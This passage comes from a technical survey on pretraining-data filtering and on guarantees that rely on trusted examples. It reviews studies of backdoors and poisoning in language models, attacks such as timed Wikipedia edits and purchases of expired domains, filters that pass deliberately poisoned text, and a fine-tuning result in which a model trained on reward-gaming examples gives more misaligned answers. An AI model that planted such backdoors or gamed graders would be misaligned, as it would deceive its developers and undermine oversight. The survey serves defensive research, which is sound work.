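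Such losses can outweigh the benefits of filtering. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes a 2021 study by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse on a wide range of tasks because the filter's standard represented those tasks poorly.

The losses are greatest for languages other than English. The English-language filter that Mohri and colleagues tested removed 72 per cent of the tokens in their sample. Keeping those tokens eventually gave better results even on English text, so discarding them may hurt a developer who cares only about English. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends web-text processing to 1,868 combinations of language and script, but the data for many of the smaller languages is almost entirely Bible or Wikipedia text. A reference corpus can't help much with these languages, because the crawl has little other text to select.

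*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that the leading filters were developed and tested only for English. It describes FineWeb2-HQ, which trains a separate classifier for each of 20 languages and improves multilingual models. Numerical representations that work across languages can capture signs of quality, which may reduce the need for a reference corpus in every language.

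One remedy for classifiers that undervalue certain topics and styles is to combine several with different standards. Su and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both rated highly only 10 per cent of the pages that either one did, so a page that one classifier undervalues has a good chance of being kept because another rates it highly. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also point to Nemotron-CLIMB, which groups text and searches for the best mixture of the groups, so that a single score doesn't determine how much of each subject to include.

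Su and colleagues also tried to make low-quality pages usable by having a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. Replacing these pages in a training set with the rewritten versions raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 54.0 per cent. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1 per cent, possibly because the rewriting introduced errors. Su and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten pages were accurate or faithful to the originals.

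## Do the guarantees hold for a filtered web corpus?

Filtering against a well-chosen reference corpus raises a model's average benchmark scores. A semi-verified guarantee is stronger, because it limits the learner's error no matter how an adversary chooses the bad data. But the guarantee depends on four assumptions, none of which a filtered web corpus fully meets: the verified examples come from the target distribution, the learner knows a lower bound on α, the good data have bounded spread, and the learner chooses among whole hypotheses.

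### Verified examples from the target distribution

Charikar and colleagues require verified points from p*, but a reference corpus comes from a different distribution, p_ref. So even if the other three assumptions held, the guarantee would apply to p_ref rather than p*. With DCLM's reference, the developers would know only that their model was good at imitating Reddit explanations and instruction data.

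The selection proofs also require the list of candidates to be independent of the verified points, which fails if the adversary has seen those points. Many reference corpora and the classifiers trained on them are public. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assume that an attacker can run published filtering tools and so find out roughly what a filter will accept.

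### A known lower bound on α

Developers choose a filter's cut-off by comparing trained models, not by estimating α, the fraction of the web that is reliable. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pages therefore does not imply that α is 1/10.

If "reliable" means that nobody planted the page to change a model, α is probably very close to 1. The corpus is then already close to p*, because if a share α of it comes from p* and the rest is planted, the total variation distance between the corpus and p* is at most 1 − α. A learner can give a single accurate answer whenever α is well above one half, but "accurate" here means close to p*, and the corpus already meets that standard when so little of it is planted.

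Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, implanted a backdoor in a language model with poisoned text that made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. The distance between the clean and poisoned corpora is therefore at most 0.0000016. A learner with a guarantee of ε = 0.01 could reproduce the poisoned corpus exactly, including the backdoor, and still be well within that limit.

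### Good data with bounded spread

In mean estimation, a fake point's distance from the real ones also limits how far it can shift the average. But a text filter measures a page's vocabulary, style or topic, not how the page changes the model. A false statement in textbook prose can be very close to the reference text on those features and still do a lot of damage to the model.

A learner could instead measure spread in the gradients, as Charikar and colleagues do with the quantity S. But web text includes many rare languages and subjects, and the gradients of those pages may be far from the average. Limiting the influence of unusual pages would then also limit what the model learns about those languages and subjects.

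*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes this trade-off for linear regression in which the learner caps each example's influence. A low cap loses information from rare examples, and a high cap gives the poison more influence. Suppose the probability that a clean example's squared size exceeds t falls as t^(−q). With the best cap, the excess loss on clean data grows as (1 − α)^(q/(q+2)) if the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, and as (1 − α)^(2−2/q) if there are far more examples than that. In a smooth problem without such extreme examples, the excess loss grows as (1 − α)².

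For q = 3 and a corrupted share of 0.1 per cent, the three expressions give about 0.016, 0.0001 and 0.000001, ignoring constants. Halder and colleagues also trained language models on partly corrupted text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed a non-integer power of the corrupted share, which the smooth case can't explain. They didn't study backdoors, which can do harm without noticeably changing the loss on clean text.

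### Scoring documents one at a time

The semi-verified guarantee that Chen and colleagues describe depends on having a list of whole hypotheses, at least one of which is good whatever the adversary did. A filter scores each page separately, so it does not produce such a list.

If the filter keeps a share g of the good pages and a share b of the bad ones, the reliable fraction of the filtered corpus is

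αg/(αg + (1 − α)b).

This is higher than α only if b is smaller than g. The method doesn't ensure that, because harmful text can resemble the reference as closely as good text does.

Graf and colleagues measured the two shares for text planted in the comment sections of web pages, using archived pages to simulate the planting. A standard curation process kept 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of those with natural ones. If one in 1,000 pages with comments had contained planted text before filtering, about one in 1,300 would have contained it afterwards.

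A filter can even pass bad text more often than real text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. In a sample checked by hand, 110 of 158 text documents and 109 of 164 code documents contained at least one error. DCLM's quality classifier passed 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text, but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the crawl.

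The complete DCLM pipeline, which also applies simple rules, kept just 0.1 per cent of the Poison Fountain text. It removed the rest because of its format. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, and the pipeline kept only 0.2 per cent of genuine technical documentation too. The FineWeb and C4 pipelines kept 13.0 and 50.8 per cent of the Poison Fountain text, respectively.

The pipeline behind the StarCoder2 models kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of real files from GitHub. Errors appeared in 66.5 per cent of the hand-checked code before filtering and 65.2 per cent afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also tried three published poisoning attacks, and the pipelines kept poisoned and clean versions at similar rates, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. They didn't train models on Poison Fountain's output, so how much harm it would do is unknown.

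Having a language model check each document doesn't easily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

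### Choosing among whole models

A developer could get closer to the theory by training several models on differently filtered data and choosing one by its average loss on verified examples. The bound for this selection holds regardless of how the models were trained, as long as the verified examples come from the distribution of real use. The bound also holds in practice, but it covers only average performance on p*.

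Suppose one candidate is a clean model and another is identical to it except when a hidden trigger appears in the input. If the trigger occurs in one example in a million, the two error rates differ by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The chance that 10,000 verified examples all lack the trigger is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

In that case, both models give the same output on every verified example, so average loss, maximum likelihood and the Scheffé test all produce a tie.

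A verified dataset would need about three million examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger even once. One occurrence might not be enough. If it raised the loss on that example by 5, the average loss over three million examples would rise by less than 0.000002. Two clean models from separate training runs could easily differ by more than that.

The attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in p*. The backdoored model is then exactly as close to p* as the clean one, so a learner that selects it still meets its guarantee. More verified examples from p* can't help, because the guarantee covers only inputs drawn from p*, and the attacker supplies an input containing the trigger.

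Selecting from the list also fails if none of the candidates is clean, which is possible because models trained on the same crawl may all have learned the same backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show that ordinary tests reveal little about poisoning. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to make them agents that carry out commands on a computer. Before this further training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. The finished agents never showed the planted behaviour on one set of ordinary requests, and showed it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples on another.

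When the trigger was present, the result depended on the model's size and the kind of trigger. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a test request if the planted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts, which gives higher success rates than a single attempt would.

| Parameters | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
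| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

### The number of poisoned documents

Before 2025, researchers usually described pretraining attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. That made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

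They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so they measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

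The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

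*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Souly and colleagues found a threshold of 250, so the threshold isn't universal.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reaches the opposite conclusion for another kind of fine-tuning attack. 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, which suggests that the percentage of poisoned examples matters. This comparison alone doesn't settle the question, because the result would be the same if the attack only needed some fixed number of poisoned examples below 2,000.

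When the harm depends on the number of poisoned documents, the reliable fraction α is a poor measure of safety. A filter that removes 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250. Adding clean text raises α further but doesn't reduce that number.

Later training can weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study survived that training and were stronger in larger models.

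Graf and colleagues found the reverse for planted opinions, such as a preference for one car maker over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that clean training examples rarely contain a trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to one.

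### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. A model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself, even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, but it never answered in German.

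Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which were for users with other names or no name and left out the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A model trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists, but no ordinary ones, answered in German at most 4 per cent of the time.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples don't show whether the German goes with the name or the task, because the two always appear together. The model can fit these examples most easily by linking German to the task of listing numbers. Ordinary conversations don't involve that task, so the link has no visible effect there. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name to explain the German.

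Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones of the same kind, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train a model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. Adding more poisoned examples without clean data can't raise L above about 0.03, because the term c/a remains. The formula fails for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

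The effect also appears with more worrying behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a task's criteria under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3 per cent of the time before training, 6.7 per cent after training on these examples alone, and 15.7 per cent after training on a mix in which 80 per cent of the examples were clean. Under an ordinary prompt the rate stayed at 4.5 per cent, so a test without the special prompt would have missed the change.

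The clean data usually has to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They used small models and mostly fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether this also happens when a large model trains on a web corpus.

These results rule out a perfect filter that scores each document separately. The same 5,000 lists were harmless in one dataset and produced a backdoor in another. Such a filter gives each list the same score both times, so it either discards harmless data in the first case or keeps harmful data in the second.

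### Where filtering works

Filtering can still remove a broad subject from what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first selected the documents with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 per cent of the total. The strong version removed all of these, while the weaker version, in the last stage of training, removed only those that a classifier also labelled as being on the unwanted subject. Both steps together used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

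O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with questions about related but harmless facts. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were easy to guess (always picking the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time), so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options. The filtered models scored near chance on this harder test, with no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

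The ignorance was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those later safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models.

This task is easier than stopping a backdoor. The unwanted text has a recognisable vocabulary, and its writers weren't trying to get past a filter. Learning a whole subject probably takes many documents, so the few that slip through do little harm, whereas 250 can be enough for a backdoor. The developers also knew what they wanted to remove and could tolerate discarding more than necessary. Their classifier learned from expert-labelled examples of the unwanted text instead of judging pages by their resemblance to a general standard of quality.

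Even so, a filter controls only what the model learns in training. The filtered models could still answer questions on the filtered-out subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which could happen if the model could search the web. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

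## What if the trusted set is itself flawed?

The proofs for choosing from a list of candidates assume that the verified examples are independent draws from p*. In practice, a trusted set may come from a slightly different distribution or contain a few false points. The learner may also have used it so often that the candidates depend on it.

### Bias

Suppose the verified points come from a Gaussian whose mean is a distance Δ from the true mean μ. With unbiased points, the projection test gave the good candidate μ* a margin of at least D/2 − ε over a rival at distance D. The bias can move the average towards the rival by up to Δ, which reduces the margin to D/2 − ε − Δ. If the learner tests only pairs at least 4ε + 2Δ apart, the margin is still at least

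(4ε + 2Δ)/2 − ε − Δ = ε.

Chen and colleagues' proof for unbiased points then works with the same number of points. Every candidate at least 4ε + 2Δ from μ* loses to μ*, so the output is within 5ε + 2Δ of μ. For ε = 2, Δ = 1 and 20 candidates, four verified points are still enough, but the error bound rises from 10 to 12.

The learner doesn't need Δ if it picks the candidate nearest to the average of the verified points, since that candidate wins all its tests. But without a bound on Δ, we can't tell how large the error might be.

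More verified data can't remove the 2Δ error. Suppose the untrusted data form two equal clusters, around 0 and 2Δ, and the verified points centre on Δ. The true mean could be 0, with the trusted set biased upward by Δ, or 2Δ, with it biased downward by Δ. Even a million verified points would look the same in both cases, so a learner that picks 0 or 2Δ from the list is off by 2Δ in one of them. Answering Δ, which isn't on the list, would halve the worst-case error.

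Only the part of the bias that lies along the line between two candidates affects the test. In 10,000 dimensions, a bias of length 50 in a random direction typically moves the average by about 0.5 along any given line. An adversary who knows the direction of the bias can do much more damage by planting a cluster in that direction.

### False points

In the earlier example with ε = 2, μ* was at 0 on the line, the true mean at 2, the midpoint at 4 and the rival at 8. Suppose the learner has 60 verified points and one is false. The positions of the other 59 add up to about 118, so if the false point lies beyond 122, about 120 past the true mean, the average passes 4 and the learner picks the rival. The learner might detect a point that extreme. With two false points, each needs to be only about 60 past the true mean. Genuine points in 10,000 dimensions are about 100 from it, so distance alone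 wouldn't reveal the false ones.

The median of group averages, used earlier to handle heavy tails, also solves this problem. Suppose the learner splits the 60 points at random into 15 groups of four and takes the median, which is the eighth of the 15 averages along the line. A false point can spoil only its own group, so if seven points are false, at least eight groups are clean. If those eight averages are on the right side of the midpoint, the median is too. As before, an average of four clean points crosses the midpoint only about 3 times in 100,000, so even with 19 rivals the total risk is below 1 per cent. Sixty points with up to seven false ones therefore give the same guarantee as four clean points.

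In general, the number of groups must be more than twice the number of false points, as de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, require in their error bound. Smaller groups tolerate more false points, but their averages are less reliable:

| Grouping of 60 points | False points tolerated | Chance that a clean group is on the wrong side |
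|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 60 | 0 | Negligible |
| 5 groups of 12 | 2 | Negligible |
| 15 groups of 4 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 30 groups of 2 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 60 groups of 1 | 29 | 2.3% |

With 15 groups, eight false points can defeat the test if each falls in a different group. This happens only about 16 per cent of the time when the learner draws the groups at random after the adversary has fixed its points. The number of groups also has to grow with the trusted set. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed number of groups tolerates a shrinking share of false points. Fifteen groups would still tolerate only seven false points in a trusted set of 60,000.

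Even a robust method leaves some error. Let η be the false share of the trusted set. If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, no amount of data brings the worst-case error below the order of σ√η, and de Juan and Mazuelas prove that the median of group averages achieves an error of this order. For Gaussian data, the ordinary median reduces the error to the order of ση, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024). At η = 0.05, these errors are about 0.22σ and 0.05σ, ignoring constants.

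Tests that count points are less sensitive to false points. One false point among 447 changes the share used in a Scheffé test, or a classifier's measured error rate, by at most 0.0022, whereas its effect on average log loss has no limit.

### Reuse

A trusted set is no longer a fair test of classifiers that were built using earlier results from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* demonstrates this with an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst keeps attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and isn't too small, then builds a classifier in which 500 of them vote. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63 per cent, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent.

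On the held-out examples, each chosen attribute has a correlation of about 0.015 by chance. Over 500 attributes, this moves the vote about 7.6 towards the right answer, while the vote's standard deviation is about 22. This shift of a third of a standard deviation makes the classifier right about 63 per cent of the time, but it disappears on new data.

The simplest remedy is to use new verified examples in every round. Choosing among 20 models in each of ten rounds, with γ = 0.1 and an overall failure probability of 5 per cent, takes about 450 examples per round, or 4,500 in total.

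The same paper gives an algorithm called Thresholdout that reuses one held-out set by revealing very little about it. When the analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the training and held-out averages. If they are close, it returns the training average. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

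The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are very large, so the formula requires about 1.4 million examples to answer 100 questions to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one. In the experiment, which used less conservative settings, 10,000 examples were enough to prevent overfitting.

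For a small trusted set, the paper's other method, SparseValidate, is more practical. The analyst learns only whether each check failed, and the method stops after a fixed number of failures. With 100 checks and at most two failures, there are at most 5,051 possible sequences of answers. So however the analyst reacts to the answers, the candidates come from a list of at most 505,100 that doesn't depend on the trusted set. By the formula for average loss, about 840 verified examples are enough for γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes another way to confirm final results, which covers a much wider class of hypotheses than Thresholdout does.

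### Tampering with curated sources

Even a carefully edited source can contain planted text. Editors of Wikipedia, a common reference corpus, usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers download periodic snapshots instead of the live site. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot process would copy a given article. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if an editor soon reversed it. The researchers estimate that this could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles, ignoring limits on how fast people can edit and blocks on attackers. Their estimates for other languages range from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

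Some image datasets list only captions and web addresses, so users must download the images for themselves. When a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images that the dataset's creators saw. In 2023, $60 was enough to control 0.01 per cent of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

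They proposed a defence for each attack. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors would then catch 90 per cent of vandalism in time, up from 50 per cent with a five-minute window. For image lists, the creators can publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file does. Six datasets adopted this. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

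Neither defence stops edits that follow the rules. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how factual edits about animal welfare, which had survived Wikipedia's normal review, influenced language models.

### Checking where data came from

Recent work extends hashing to whole datasets and training pipelines. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a Merkle tree, which hashes every example together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. Changing one label changes that code, so a developer can detect tampering by comparing the code with a signed copy before training. Proving that one example belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes.

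*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that record which data, code and settings produced a model and are tied to the exact file a user downloads. *Sentry* (2025) adapts software-signing tools, including public logs of signatures, to the large files used in machine learning. If the data are confidential, a developer could use the method in *ZKPROV* (2025) to prove which dataset a model was trained on without revealing the data.

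The same tools can help show that a list of candidates was independent of the trusted set. If the learner publishes a hash of the list before anyone draws the verified examples, it can't change the list later without detection. But a signature shows only that the data haven't changed since someone signed them, not that the labels were correct to begin with.

### Honest mistakes in curated sets

Such mistakes are common. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), automated reviewers flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven reviews they made at that stage. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports mistakes in all six physics benchmarks that experts audited.

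Random mistakes in the trusted set mostly make it harder to tell which model is better, but consistent ones can make the worse model score higher. Suppose 10 per cent of the verified labels are wrong in a predictable way. A perfect model then scores 90 per cent, while one that has learned the same mistakes scores 100. A model that repeats those mistakes and adds almost as many of its own still outscores the perfect model, though its true error rate is nearly 20 per cent. That limit of 20 per cent is the 2Δ from earlier, and more labels from the same source don't reduce it.

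Consistent mistakes are also hard to find automatically. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) checked a benchmark of document pages by hand and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent of the test pages. A standard tool estimated an error rate of 2 to 6 per cent and found at most 23 per cent of the wrong labels. The tool relies on a model trained on the same labels, so the model learns the mistakes as if they were correct. The manual review took seven annotators about two years.

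Using several trusted sets helps only if their mistakes are independent. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had copied errors from earlier ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

### Poison in a defence's clean data

Many defences against data poisoning need a small set of clean examples, and *SCR* (2026) shows that new ones still do. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the set isn't clean.

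| Defence | Measure | False examples in the trusted set | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defence or random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| I-BAU | Backdoor success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoor success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Accuracy with wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

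Meta-Weight-Net kept more than half of its benefit when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong, but a single poisoned image ruined the frequency detector. *GARD* (2026) reports similar sensitivity in a defence that uses 20 clean images for each of 1,000 classes. Adding one poisoned image to the trusted images for the attacker's target class raised the attack's success rate from 0.8 to 19 per cent, and adding two raised it to 69 per cent. This defence trains the model on the trusted images, so poisoned ones can reinforce the backdoor. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) is more robust. When 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the same trigger, its main version's score fell only from 0.984 to 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

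Human inspection may not make a trusted set clean enough. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional data labellers to check sets of 1,000 small photographs, 10 per cent of them poisoned. When the attack changed both the image and the label, the inspectors missed 10.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. They also rejected about 9 per cent of the clean ones, so roughly 1.3 per cent of the examples they accepted would be poisoned, more than the 0.8 per cent that was enough to defeat I-BAU in the table. When the attack changed only the image, the inspectors missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned examples, hardly better than if they had chosen at random.

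Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned examples follow a different pattern from clean ones, so they tend to end up in the second part. The method repeats this with several models and keeps the examples that most consistently belong in the first part. In tests on CIFAR-10 with twelve different attacks, it selected 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. In one test, the frequency detector found 88.5 per cent of the poisoned examples using images selected this way, and 89.3 per cent using a truly clean set.

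Meta-Sift assumes that most of the data is clean. If α is below one half, a model trained on the adversary's part may do just as badly on the real part, and the method could select the adversary's examples as the trusted set.
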